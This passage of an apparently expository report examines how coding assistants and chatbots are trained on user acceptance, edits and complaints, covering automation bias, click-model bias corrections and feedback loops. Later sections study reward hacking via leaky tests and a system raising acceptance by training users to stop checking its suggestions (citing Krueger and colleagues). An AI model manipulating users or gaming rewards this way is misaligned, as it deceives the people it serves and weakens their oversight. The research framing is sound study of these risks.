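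The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it appears. The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall, so always predicting rejection would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The model without the labels did slightly worse than that, probably because it had so little data to learn from. Some labels also revealed the answer. "Deferring Thought For Later", for example, applies by definition to a programmer who accepts a suggestion before fully checking it, and the acceptance rate in that state was 98%.

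A larger study, *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids this circularity by using only information available before the suggestion appears. It compared accepted with rejected suggestions on dozens of measures, using about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's coding assistant made to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. Suggestions tended to be accepted more often when the developer had accepted more in the past and when acceptance had been more common on the project. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

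Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance from twelve measures, none of which described the suggestion's content. On a dataset with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter language model they used for comparison did no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that acceptance follows the user and the project, but it does not show that developers accepted suggestions without judging them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers satisfied with the tool come to trust it and use it more, and that the tool fits some projects better than others. A developer who writes routine code might accept most suggestions because most of them are right. The study did not test whether the suggested code worked, and length and similarity are poor measures of quality. Jiang and colleagues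 also note that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends, cannot be observed when the suggestion appears.

One of the two most useful predictors was the version of the editor, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the version of the model. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions. The company attributed this to libraries having changed while the model still relied on older training data. If so, developers were responding to a real decline in quality.

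A steady habit of accepting suggestions does less damage to training than carelessly accepting a particular mistake. If a developer accepts everything, each suggestion they see earns the same reward, so their record doesn't favour one over another. The habit still teaches the model that showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing. It could also teach the model to recognise the kinds of project where people accept freely, and to be less selective there.

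### Accepting first and checking later

The programmers often accepted a suggestion before deciding whether it was right. Mozannar and colleagues labelled this "Deferring Thought For Later" and counted 61 instances. Some programmers accepted a suggestion so they could read it in the editor's usual colouring instead of in grey. Others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. In one example, Copilot wrote a class one line at a time, and an early line called a function that did not exist yet, so the programmer could not tell whether the line was right until a later suggestion supplied the function.

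The suggestions programmers postponed checking were not significantly longer than the ones they checked first, although the team had expected them to be. But programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without fully checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. They began checking about 53% of the postponed suggestions immediately after accepting them, and may have checked the rest later or not at all.

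Postponed judgement differs from deference because the programmer still means to judge the suggestion, but the log records both as a press of the Tab key. If the company trains on the suggestion as accepted, it rewards the model for code that the programmer may be about to rewrite. Mozannar and colleagues warn that postponing judgement inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

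Postponing checks until after acceptance also distorts measurements of how long programmers spend checking. When programmers postponed checking suggestions, they accepted them an average of 3.25 seconds after they appeared. Including the checking done after acceptance raised the average to 15.21 seconds. A company that sees only the first figure could wrongly conclude that programmers barely look at the code, or that its suggestions take almost no time to evaluate.

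### When trusting the tool is rational

Defenders of acceptance data can reply that checking takes time and that relying on a good tool is often sensible. Suppose 98% of a tool's suggestions are right, checking one takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes 10 minutes to fix. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 seconds, or 9.6 seconds per suggestion, less than the 30 seconds it takes, so the user does better to accept without checking. If an error takes two hours to fix, checking saves about 115 seconds on average and is well worth doing.

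The research on automation bias offers some support for this reply. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so the aid helped more than its failures hurt. Rosbach and colleagues also found that their experts did better overall with AI. Someone who follows advice that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so a few such errors do not prove carelessness.

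But the comparison depends on how much each error matters. Skitka's total counts every event equally, while on a real flight a single missed warning could outweigh many correct responses. The aid also did not seem to save the students any effort. They found the task just as difficult as the other group did and steered no better.

Even when reliance is rational, it limits what a company can learn from an acceptance. A user who accepts a suggestion because the last hundred were good is judging the tool's record, so a flawed suggestion receives the same reward as a sound one. Reliance can also stop being rational if the tool gets worse. With the figures above, and if each error wastes 10 minutes, checking becomes worthwhile once more than about 6% of suggestions are wrong. But a user who has stopped checking may take a long time to notice that the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%, and will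 keep accepting suggestions in the meantime.

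## The case that the signal is biased but can be corrected

Search engines had this problem long before coding assistants did. People click on a result partly because it is good and partly because the engine put it at the top. Search researchers have known this for over twenty years and have trained on clicks anyway, because clicks are plentiful and easy to collect. They treat a click like a reading from a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms. Anyone who knows the size of the error can subtract it. On this view, deference is a reason to measure how much it affects which suggestions users accept, and the record of what they accept is still worth using.

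### Eye movements and clicks

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results about equally often, and at lower results much less. Results that users rarely look at receive few clicks, however good they are, an effect called position bias.

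Where the students looked does not fully explain their clicks, because they clicked the top result far more often than the second. The top result might have been better, so the researchers altered Google's results for some students, swapping the top two or reversing the whole list, and asked other people to judge how relevant each result looked. None of the students suspected the results had been altered. With Google's normal order, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the top one 19 times out of 20 when it was more relevant. When the second was more relevant, they chose it only 2 times out of 7. With the top two swapped, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The researchers called this effect "trust bias" because users click a result near the top out of trust in the engine's ranking.

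Relevance still affected which results students clicked. When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did look further down for something better. But the results they clicked were less relevant on average than those other students clicked. Accepting a suggestion may likewise mean only that it was the best one available.

Joachims and colleagues recommended using clicks to compare search results instead of grading each one. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third. These comparisons matched human judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

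Other comparisons are easier to get right by accident. One rule assumes that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. If a user blindly clicked the top result every time, 62.4% of the comparisons would still be correct, because Google usually puts the better result first. Agreement with expert judges can therefore reflect the quality of Google's ranking rather than the user's judgement.

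Comparisons also need alternatives, which Smart Reply provides by showing three suggestions at once. But an editor usually shows one grey suggestion at a time, and an agent asks permission for one command, so for these products a company needs a way to interpret each acceptance separately.

### A model of the click

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, point out another problem with comparing clicked and skipped results. Those comparisons only ever favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to turn the ranking upside down. Their alternative is a model of how clicks arise. A user clicks a result if they look at it and judge it to be relevant:

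P(click) = θ × [ε⁺*r* + ε⁻(1 − *r*)].

θ is the chance that the user looks at a result in a given position, and *r* is the chance that the result is relevant. ε⁺ is the chance that a user who looks at a relevant result judges it relevant, and ε⁻ is the chance that a user who looks at an irrelevant result judges it relevant. θ, ε⁺ and ε⁻ all depend on the position. Position bias is a difference in θ between positions, and trust bias appears mainly as a higher ε⁻ near the top.

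Suppose users look at the top result 90% of the time and the fourth result 60% of the time. Suppose also that when they look at a result, they recognise a relevant one 95% of the time in either position, but mistake an irrelevant result for a relevant one 40% of the time at the top and 10% of the time in fourth place. If half of the results in each position are relevant, users click the top result 60.8% of the time and the fourth 31.5% of the time.

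The standard correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides the click rate by the chance that the user looked. This removes position bias but not trust bias, so the corrected rate is still 67.5% for the top position and 52.5% for the fourth, although the results in both positions are equally good.

Agarwal and colleagues also reduce the weight of each click according to how likely it is to be a mistake. Their formula, which assumes that half of all results are relevant, makes the two positions equal in the example. But if only 20% of the results in each position are relevant, the top position scores 36% and the fourth 24%. More generally, weighting cannot bring an irrelevant result's score down to zero as long as users sometimes click it.

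### Subtracting, then dividing

Vardasbi and colleagues (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, solve this by subtracting the undeserved clicks first. The method carries over directly to suggestions. Let *B* be the acceptance rate for bad suggestions, *G* the acceptance gap and *s* the share of suggestions that are good. Users accept bad suggestions at rate *B* and good ones at rate *B* + *G*, so the overall acceptance rate is

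*A* = (1 − *s*)*B* + *s*(*B* + *G*) = *B* + *Gs*.

Rearranging gives

*s* = (*A* − *B*) / *G*.

This is called an affine correction, because it combines a shift with a change of scale. The same formula works on a single record. If *c* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the corrected value is (*c* − *B*)/*G*. The corrected value of any one record may be far from the truth, but the average is 1 for good suggestions and 0 for bad ones.

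The careful user from earlier accepts 95% of good suggestions and 20% of bad ones, and the deferential user accepts 97% and 86%. The correction gives these values:

| | Careful user | Deferential user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an acceptance | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Value of a rejection | −0.27 | −7.82 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 80% | 94.8% |
| Corrected share of good suggestions | 80% | 80% |

The two users' acceptance rates differ by almost 15 points, but both corrected figures match the true share. The table also shows that a rejection from the deferential user, who rarely rejects anything, counts about six times as much as an acceptance.

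The correction addresses one objection to training on a deferential user. Under Cursor's simplified reward, bad suggestions shown to this user receive 0.61 on average, so the model learns to show them. If the reward is instead the corrected value minus 0.25, good suggestions average 0.75 and bad ones −0.25 for either of the two users. With enough data, the model would learn to hold back bad suggestions even from the deferential user's responses.

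*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a 2025 work on learning from clicks, adopts the click model behind this correction and notes that the model includes most earlier models of users as special cases.

### The price of a small gap

Correcting the average makes each record noisier. Subtracting *B* does not change the variance (how widely values scatter around their average), but dividing by *G* multiplies it by 1/*G*². This factor is about 1.8 for the careful user, whose gap is 0.75, and about 83 for the deferential user, whose gap is 0.11.

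The difference in data needed is smaller than those figures suggest, because the deferential user's responses vary less before correction. The variance of an accept-or-reject record is *A*(1 − *A*), or 0.16 for the careful user and 0.049 for the deferential one. Correction raises these variances to 0.28 and 4.07. To estimate the share of good suggestions with a standard error of five percentage points, a company would need about 114 records from the careful user and 1,630 from the deferential one.

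Large products have enough data for that. Cursor's Tab model, for example, handled hundreds of millions of requests a day. A small company, or a large one that wants to correct each customer's records separately, might do better with a cruder but less noisy method.

The formula divides by the gap, so it fails when the gap is zero. The user then accepts good and bad suggestions equally often, so *A* equals *B* whatever the share of good suggestions, and no amount of data can recover that share. In Zhu and colleagues' model of effort, this happens when users stop thinking about suggestions.

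### Finding the rates

The correction requires *B* and *G*, which the log does not contain. Search researchers first tried to fill this gap by changing what users see. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a method in which the search engine randomly swaps the top result with a lower one, such as the fourth. Chance decides which results move, so those left at the top are as relevant on average as those moved down. If the results left at the top get clicks 30% of the time and those moved to fourth place get them 15% of the time, users seem to look at the fourth position half as often as the top one. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) notes that swapping neighbouring results also yields reliable comparisons between them. However, randomising gives some users a worse list.

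Swapping alone cannot measure trust bias, because a lower click rate in fourth place could mean that users look at the result less or that they trust it less. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimated the rates from ordinary logs using expectation-maximisation. Starting with guesses for the rates, the program calculates how likely it is that the user looked at each result and that the result was relevant. It then uses those probabilities to improve the rates, and repeats both steps until the rates stop changing much. It estimates relevance from features of each search and result, so it can learn from results that appear only once.

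They applied this to searches in Gmail and Google Drive. Users nearly always recognised a relevant result once they had looked at it, whatever its position. Most errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top. The equivalent in suggestion products would be users who rarely reject good suggestions but often accept bad ones, like the deferential user.

In a live test in Gmail with about 100 million searches per version, the new correction increased the share of searches that led to a click by 0.33%, compared with a correction for position alone. The margin of error was 0.28 points. The gain is small, and clicks are an odd way to measure it, because the correction was meant to stop counting clicks that didn't reflect a result's relevance.

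A company can measure more directly how often users accept bad suggestions by planting ones it knows to be wrong. Anthropic ran a test like this with dangerous commands, and its testers let through about 86% of them. A company would also need suggestions it knows to be good, such as ones that have passed a sound outcome check. Measuring an acceptance rate of 86% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,200 planted errors. Few companies would want to put that many mistakes into customers' work, and paid testers may be more or less careful than customers.

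### When the rates are wrong

Acceptance rates also change over time. Suppose both users become slightly less careful and accept both good and bad suggestions two percentage points more often, while the company keeps using the old rates. Its corrected estimate of the share of suggestions that are good rises from 80% to 83% for the careful user and from 80% to 98% for the deferential one. The error equals the change divided by the gap between a user's acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions, so it is largest for the users whose records most need correcting. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error, but it does make the company more confident in the wrong estimate.

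Average rates cause similar trouble. If half of the users are careful and half deferential, a company that pools them finds acceptance rates of 96% for good suggestions and 53% for bad ones. If it uses those averages to estimate the share of good suggestions in each group, it gets 63% for careful users and 97% for deferential ones, when the true figure is 80% for both. If the deferential users mostly write websites, the model will appear to be excellent at websites. Jiang and colleagues found that acceptance varies with the developer and the project, so this is a realistic worry. Measuring the rates separately for each group would fix the problem, but it requires more planted items.

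Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that existing corrections deal mainly with position bias and cannot measure how much bias is left. They estimate how much information about the biases remains in the system's relevance scores and penalise it during training. This reduced the measured bias and improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position and trust bias were both present.

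### Whether training needs the correction

If the aim is only to make good suggestions more common than bad ones, an uncorrected signal might be enough. Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. They modelled GRPO. Because it rewards answers relative to one another, a general leaning towards acceptance cancels out. If *m* is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

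d*m*/d*t* = −η (*G*/σ) *m*²(1 − *m*)²,

where η sets the speed of learning, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *G* is the checker's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. This is the acceptance gap with a program in place of the user. When *G* is positive, bad answers die out. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, bad answers take over.

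If 20% of answers are bad, this equation implies that feedback from the careful user would reduce bad answers 75% as fast as feedback from a perfect judge, and feedback from the deferential user 20% as fast. But GRPO does not suit products that show one suggestion at a time, which is why RLinf avoided it. The result also doesn't cover when to show no suggestion, which is where the uncorrected reward fails for the deferential user.

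The equation also treats all bad answers alike. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined this with code tests that some incorrect programs could pass. The gap was positive overall and, as predicted, errors did not multiply. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that analysis could identify in advance. Users may have similar blind spots. Someone who catches most misspelled variable names but no security holes has a large average gap but no gap for security holes, which matter most.

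Rad and colleagues add that the two pass rates may drift as the model and its judge change together. A company that measures its users' rates once and then trains for a year is relying on those rates staying the same even as the suggestions change.

### Learning from edits

Another approach is to record how users edit suggestions as well as whether they accept them. An edit shows that the user read at least part of the suggestion, and it shows what they disliked. Tencent's Echo already trains on corrected code. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use such corrections.

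Suppose an assistant drafts an email proposing a meeting on Tuesday, and the user changes the day to Thursday and deletes a long closing paragraph. A company can train the model to imitate the edited email. It can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, to make the edited version more likely relative to the draft. Or it can treat the changes as a penalty and use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

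Each method has weaknesses. A model trained to imitate the edited version also learns any mistakes the user left in. Preference learning avoids this because it assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. Counting changes ignores how important each one is. Correcting a wrong day counts as a tiny edit and deleting the closing paragraph as a large one, even though the correction might be the only edit that matters.

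The methods also differ in how they treat a draft that the user sends unchanged, perhaps without reading it. Imitation treats it as an example to copy, and the cost method gives it a perfect score of zero, so both reward the model even if the user never read the draft. In preference learning, the draft and the sent version are identical, so the pair has no effect on training.

Misra and colleagues proved that the best method depends on the users, the data and the model. They therefore trained a separate model with each method, plus one that combined imitation and preference learning, and let a simple algorithm choose among them during use. For each new request, it picks the model whose outputs users have edited least on average so far, after an adjustment in favor of models it has rarely tried. On two sets of tasks, this approach did better than any single method across a range of settings.

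The users in these tests were simulated, and the proofs assume that people are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse. This assumption concerns only the direction of edits, so someone who sends 99 out of 100 drafts unread can satisfy it if the edits they do make are always improvements. The selection algorithm would then favour the model whose drafts this person was least inclined to change.

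### What users write next

Chatbot users don't press Tab to accept an answer, as programmers do with code suggestions, and only 1 to 3% click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, according to research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). But users often react in their next message, by saying the answer is wrong or asking for something it left out. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every such reaction in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

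Praise was a poor guide to which answers to reward. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in one of the collections they were also of lower quality. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied, so a company that rewarded praised answers would reward some that broke those rules.

The team therefore concentrated on complaints. They took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which a user had complained, and had a stronger model write new answers, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as well. A reward model then compared the answers. On one collection, when the reward model was given the complaint, it rated the answers written with the complaint higher 48% of the time, so using the complaint gave no advantage over having the stronger model answer the original request.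 When the reward model was given only the original request, the figure fell to 19%. One likely reason for the drop is that complaints often add a new request. If someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis, an answer with the label suits that person but may not be the best response to the first request.

Training on the content of complaints helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. The feedback was also hard to identify. Even with an improved prompt, a small language model correctly classified messages as praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time on the fully labelled conversations.

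Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate general lessons from personal wishes. Their system, SLIFT, breaks each message into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A factual correction changes the model's normal behaviour, because every good answer needed it. A request for an analogy from cooking is optional, so it trains a second component that determines when such an addition would suit an answer. A request for an unrelated poem produces no update. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback. However, the language model being trained also does the sorting, so if it misclassifies one person's taste as a general requirement, that taste becomes part of its normal behaviour.

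### Evidence that the user looked

In the click model, θ is an average chance of looking. Chang and colleagues tried to observe attention directly. They paid 59 people to ask chatbots about Wikipedia topics, and recorded their mouse movements and, through webcams, where they looked on the screen. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, people saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. Reading habits varied widely, and some people barely read the answers.

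A reward model given only the text predicted people's choices 55% of the time, little better than chance. One that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. Using its predictions to train eight language models with DPO raised the average improvement in quality from 0.12 to 0.35 on the study's scale. Mouse movements were more useful overall, particularly for long answers that people had to scroll through, while eye movements mattered more for short ones.

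The 64% may be too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the parts they later used to test the predictions. The participants also knew a camera was recording them and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so they probably read more than most people would.

A company that trains on acceptance would want to know whether users read each suggestion, mainly so that it could discard decisions they made without looking. When the careful user reviewed only half of the suggestions, the acceptance gap fell from 0.75 to 0.375. If the software could detect which half the user had read, it could keep only those records and restore the gap to 0.75. Webcams are an intrusive way to do this, and mouse movements may reveal little about a programmer who works from the keyboard. Detection is even harder when programmers accept a suggestion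 with the Tab key and check it afterward.

Attention data would help less with deferential users, because trust bias affects people who have already looked at the options. The students in the 2005 experiment saw both of the top results and still preferred the one Google had put first.

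## The case that the loop reinforces the model's own habits

Feedback-loop theorists worry mainly that one misleading acceptance can lead to more. The accepted suggestion becomes training data, the next version of the model makes more suggestions like it, and users accept some of those as well. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of people who label clinical notes with a model's help, warns that if people rely on the model too heavily, the labels they approve may resemble its output more than the truth. A model retrained on those labels could become more confident in its mistakes.

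Simple arithmetic helps to show when this would happen. The worked figures below are illustrations, not measurements from a real product.

### Retraining only on accepted suggestions

Suppose a company trains each new version of a model to imitate the suggestions that users accepted from the previous version, and uses no other data. Suppose also that the new version produces good and bad suggestions in exactly the proportions found in its training data. It is easiest to work with odds, meaning the number of good suggestions for each bad one. If 80% of suggestions are good, the odds are 4. Each round of retraining then gives

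new odds = old odds × (acceptance rate for good suggestions ÷ acceptance rate for bad ones).

The careful user from earlier accepts 95% of good suggestions and 20% of bad ones, so the odds that a suggestion is good are 4.75 times as high among accepted suggestions as among all suggestions. For the deferential user, who accepts 97% of good suggestions and 86% of bad ones, they are only 1.13 times as high. A third user finds certain mistakes more appealing than good work, and accepts 80% of good suggestions but 90% of bad ones.

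| Share of suggestions that are good | Careful user | Deferential user | User drawn to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After 1 round | 95% | 82% | 78% |
| After 5 rounds | over 99% | 88% | 69% |
| After 12 rounds | over 99% | 94% | 49% |

Training on the deferential user's choices still improves the model, but it takes 13 rounds to match the improvement from one round with the careful user. The model gets worse only when users accept bad suggestions more often than good ones.

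The results of this method depend heavily on whether ignored suggestions count as rejected or accepted. When the careful user reviewed only half of the suggestions, 95% of the accepted ones were still good if ignored ones counted as rejected, but only 87% if they counted as accepted. Imitating accepted suggestions is therefore safer for grey code in an editor, which disappears if ignored, than for an agent's saved edits, which stay unless the user undoes them.

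The same rule applies to any feature of a suggestion, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose half of the functions a model writes include a comment, and users accept 60% of the functions with comments and 55% of those without. After 20 rounds, about 85% of functions would include a comment. Nobody would have asked for this change, and a company might not notice the small difference in acceptance that caused it.

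### When users accept everything

Reinforcement learning gives a similar answer for a user who accepts every suggestion. Each output *a*, which the model produces with probability π(*a*), then earns the same reward, *c*. The update formula given earlier, E[*R*(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*)], becomes

E[*c* ∇ log π(*a*)] = *c* Σ π(*a*) ∇π(*a*)/π(*a*) = *c* ∇ Σ π(*a*) = *c* ∇1 = 0.

The first step writes the average as a sum and uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The reward pushes every output's probability up, but the probabilities cannot all rise at once, so the pushes cancel on average.

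Researchers rely on the same fact when they subtract a fixed amount, called a baseline, from every reward. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that this changes how noisy the updates are without biasing their direction.

The proof also covers users who accept at random, and users whose acceptance depends only on who they are or what project they are working on. For these users, every suggestion the model could make in a given situation has the same expected reward. The model can still learn from them to suggest something instead of staying silent.

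Experiments with automatic checkers mostly support the idea that indiscriminate approval slows learning without reversing it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checkers. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which left an average reward gap of only 0.2 between right and wrong answers. A language model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on maths problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it.

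### Drift, sharpening and missing alternatives

The proof concerns the average update, but a real company trains on a limited number of suggestions. Suppose an email assistant ends half of its drafts with "Kind regards" and half with "Best wishes", and users send every draft unchanged. A round of training is then like drawing a ball 100 times from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls, putting it back each time, and filling a new urn with the colours drawn. If chance produces 54 red balls, the next round starts from 54 instead of 50. Nothing moves the number back towards 50, because users are equally happy with either ending. Eventually every ball is the same colour, and the other colour cannot return.

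Geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model, and use it to explain how one variant of a gene can take over a small population without being any better. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies it to image generators trained on their own pictures. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the urn always ends up with a single colour, and that each colour's chance of being the one left equals its starting share.

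If 80 red balls stand for a correct way to do some task and 20 blue balls for a mistake, the mistake therefore takes over completely one time in five. A model makes thousands of such choices. The overall share of correct suggestions would stay near 80%, but the model would become always right on some tasks and always wrong on others. Users would stop seeing the correct answers they had sometimes seen on the tasks it now always got wrong.

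This drift is slow with a lot of data. The expected variety (the chance that two random drafts end differently) halves after about 69 rounds with 100 drafts per round, and after about 693,000 rounds with a million. Suresh and colleagues find that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data. A large company's model is therefore unlikely to stop suggesting a common phrase by chance, but it could stop suggesting a rarely used programming library much sooner.

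Reinforcement learning can have a similar problem when every output earns a positive reward. Each time the model picks the worse of two options, that option becomes more likely, which leaves fewer chances to try the better one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that one common training method can get stuck on the worse option forever. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that subtracting a baseline from each reward makes this less likely. If every suggestion earns 0.75 and the company subtracts 0.75, training leaves the model unchanged.

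The way software picks a model's output can produce a more predictable change. Many products run the model at a low temperature, a setting that makes it choose its most likely answers more often than the probabilities it gives them. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers. If the model gives one of them a 60% probability, users see it about 69% of the time. Suppose the company trains the next version to imitate the answers users accepted, and users accept everything. That version gives the answer a 69% probability, and at the same temperature users see it 84% of the time. After another round, they see it 96% of the time.

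This sharpening helps when the model's most probable answer is right, but it can outweigh weak feedback when that answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer to some question a 40% probability. At a temperature of 0.5, users see it 31% of the time. Retraining on what the careful user accepts raises the right answer's probability from 40% to 68%, but retraining on what the deferential user accepts lowers it to 33%, even though this user accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

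Some researchers think the training algorithm itself might also favour likely outputs. PPO, the algorithm in RLinf's recipe, limits the proportion by which one update can change a word's probability. With a 20% limit, one update can raise a probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. If these researchers are right, even random rewards would strengthen what a model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over this, in which other researchers attribute the reported effects to quirks of training and evaluation.

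Users also cannot accept a suggestion they never see. If a model never proposes a safer library, that library's odds are zero and remain zero when multiplied by any ratio. Filters that hide unpromising suggestions add to the problem, because the company never finds out whether users would have liked them.

None of these effects specifically favours mistakes. When users accept everything, they stop correcting the model, so it can drift and its existing preferences can strengthen. Users' choices would make it steadily worse only if users accepted some errors more often than good work, which is why the ways models have already exploited rewards matter so much to this argument.

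### Choosing among a model's own outputs

Published theory deals mainly with users who choose between several outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) begins with the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. One public dataset contains only the pictures that users asked to enlarge, so a new model trained on it is trained on users' favourites.

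In their mathematical model, the user sees *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* measures how much the user likes it. The company trains the next version on the picks. When *K* is very large, this training multiplies the probability of each output by e^*r* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The odds rule for accepted suggestions has the same form, with the acceptance rate in place of e^*r*.

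Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* rises in each round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Var(e^*r*) / e^*r*\*,

where *r*\* is the highest appeal of any output the first model could produce and Var is the variance. Users therefore get more of what they like for as long as the outputs differ in appeal. As the less appealing ones disappear, the differences shrink to nothing and the process stops. It also stops if users like everything equally, which agrees with the zero-gradient proof.

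One experiment used a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round it produced 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user chose 2,500 for training. When the user preferred aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the user preferred pictures that an image classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The mix of objects still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others.

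The proofs assume that the model can reproduce any mix of training data perfectly, that there is no sampling error, and that users' tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the last assumption by having a simulated user's tastes move slightly towards whatever the model now produces after each round. The paper proves that any output with a large enough head start will then take over, so the result depends on where the model and the user began.

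In the main experiment, about 10% of the pictures were aeroplanes at first. That share passed 95% within 20 rounds when the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes, while cats came to dominate when the user initially preferred cats. But these users had strong preferences and chose from a very large number of pictures, whereas a programmer usually accepts or rejects one suggestion at a time.

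### Changing the user

If users' tastes can change, a system can raise its acceptance rate by changing them instead of improving its suggestions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied which training methods lead a system to take this kind of shortcut. They built small tests in which a program could gain by changing its future environment, although its designers wanted it only to do well at the current step. In one test, the program had to predict two random numbers whose best estimates were both zero. Guessing too high for one made the other easier to predict in the next round.

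Programs trained with ordinary methods almost never learned this trick, because those methods adjusted the program only according to its current score. Programs trained with population-based training often did learn it. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had already made its environment easier scored well, so it was kept.

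They then simulated a news site where showing someone an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the articles visited less often. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving copies between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier changes, largely solved the problem in the small tests but not on the news site.

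Companies can create a similar incentive without population-based training. For example, a company might give different groups of users different versions of an assistant for a month and keep the version with the highest acceptance rate. A version that gradually taught people to stop checking its suggestions would have an advantage, even if its training rewarded only immediate acceptance. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated readers to change, so the results do not show how easily real users would.

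Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) studied the users' side of the loop in more detail in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They assumed that a person's interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they ignore it. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extreme.

In the simulations, a recommender chose five items out of 100 at each step. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon settled on the same five items. The selection narrowed fastest when the recommender had exact information about which items would gain interest most quickly. A little randomness sped up the narrowing for an otherwise accurate recommender, because it helped find items that users would become attached to, while larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies were to keep trying items at random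 and to keep adding new ones. A code assistant could do the same by occasionally showing solutions it rates as less likely, though some users would then get worse suggestions.

Loops can cause harm even if nobody's tastes change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 people with fixed preferences who chose one item at each step, partly based on how high the system had ranked it. Training the recommenders once made people's choices slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. Retraining them at every step kept making the choices more alike, without making people any better off. The people whose choices became most similar to others' tended to be those the system served worst.

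These simulated people already knew about 98% of how much they would enjoy an item, so they were far better informed than someone glancing at unfamiliar code. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that giving some records more weight than others could reduce the similarity and make people better off. Search researchers use the same kind of remedy for biased clicks.

### Fresh data and outside tests

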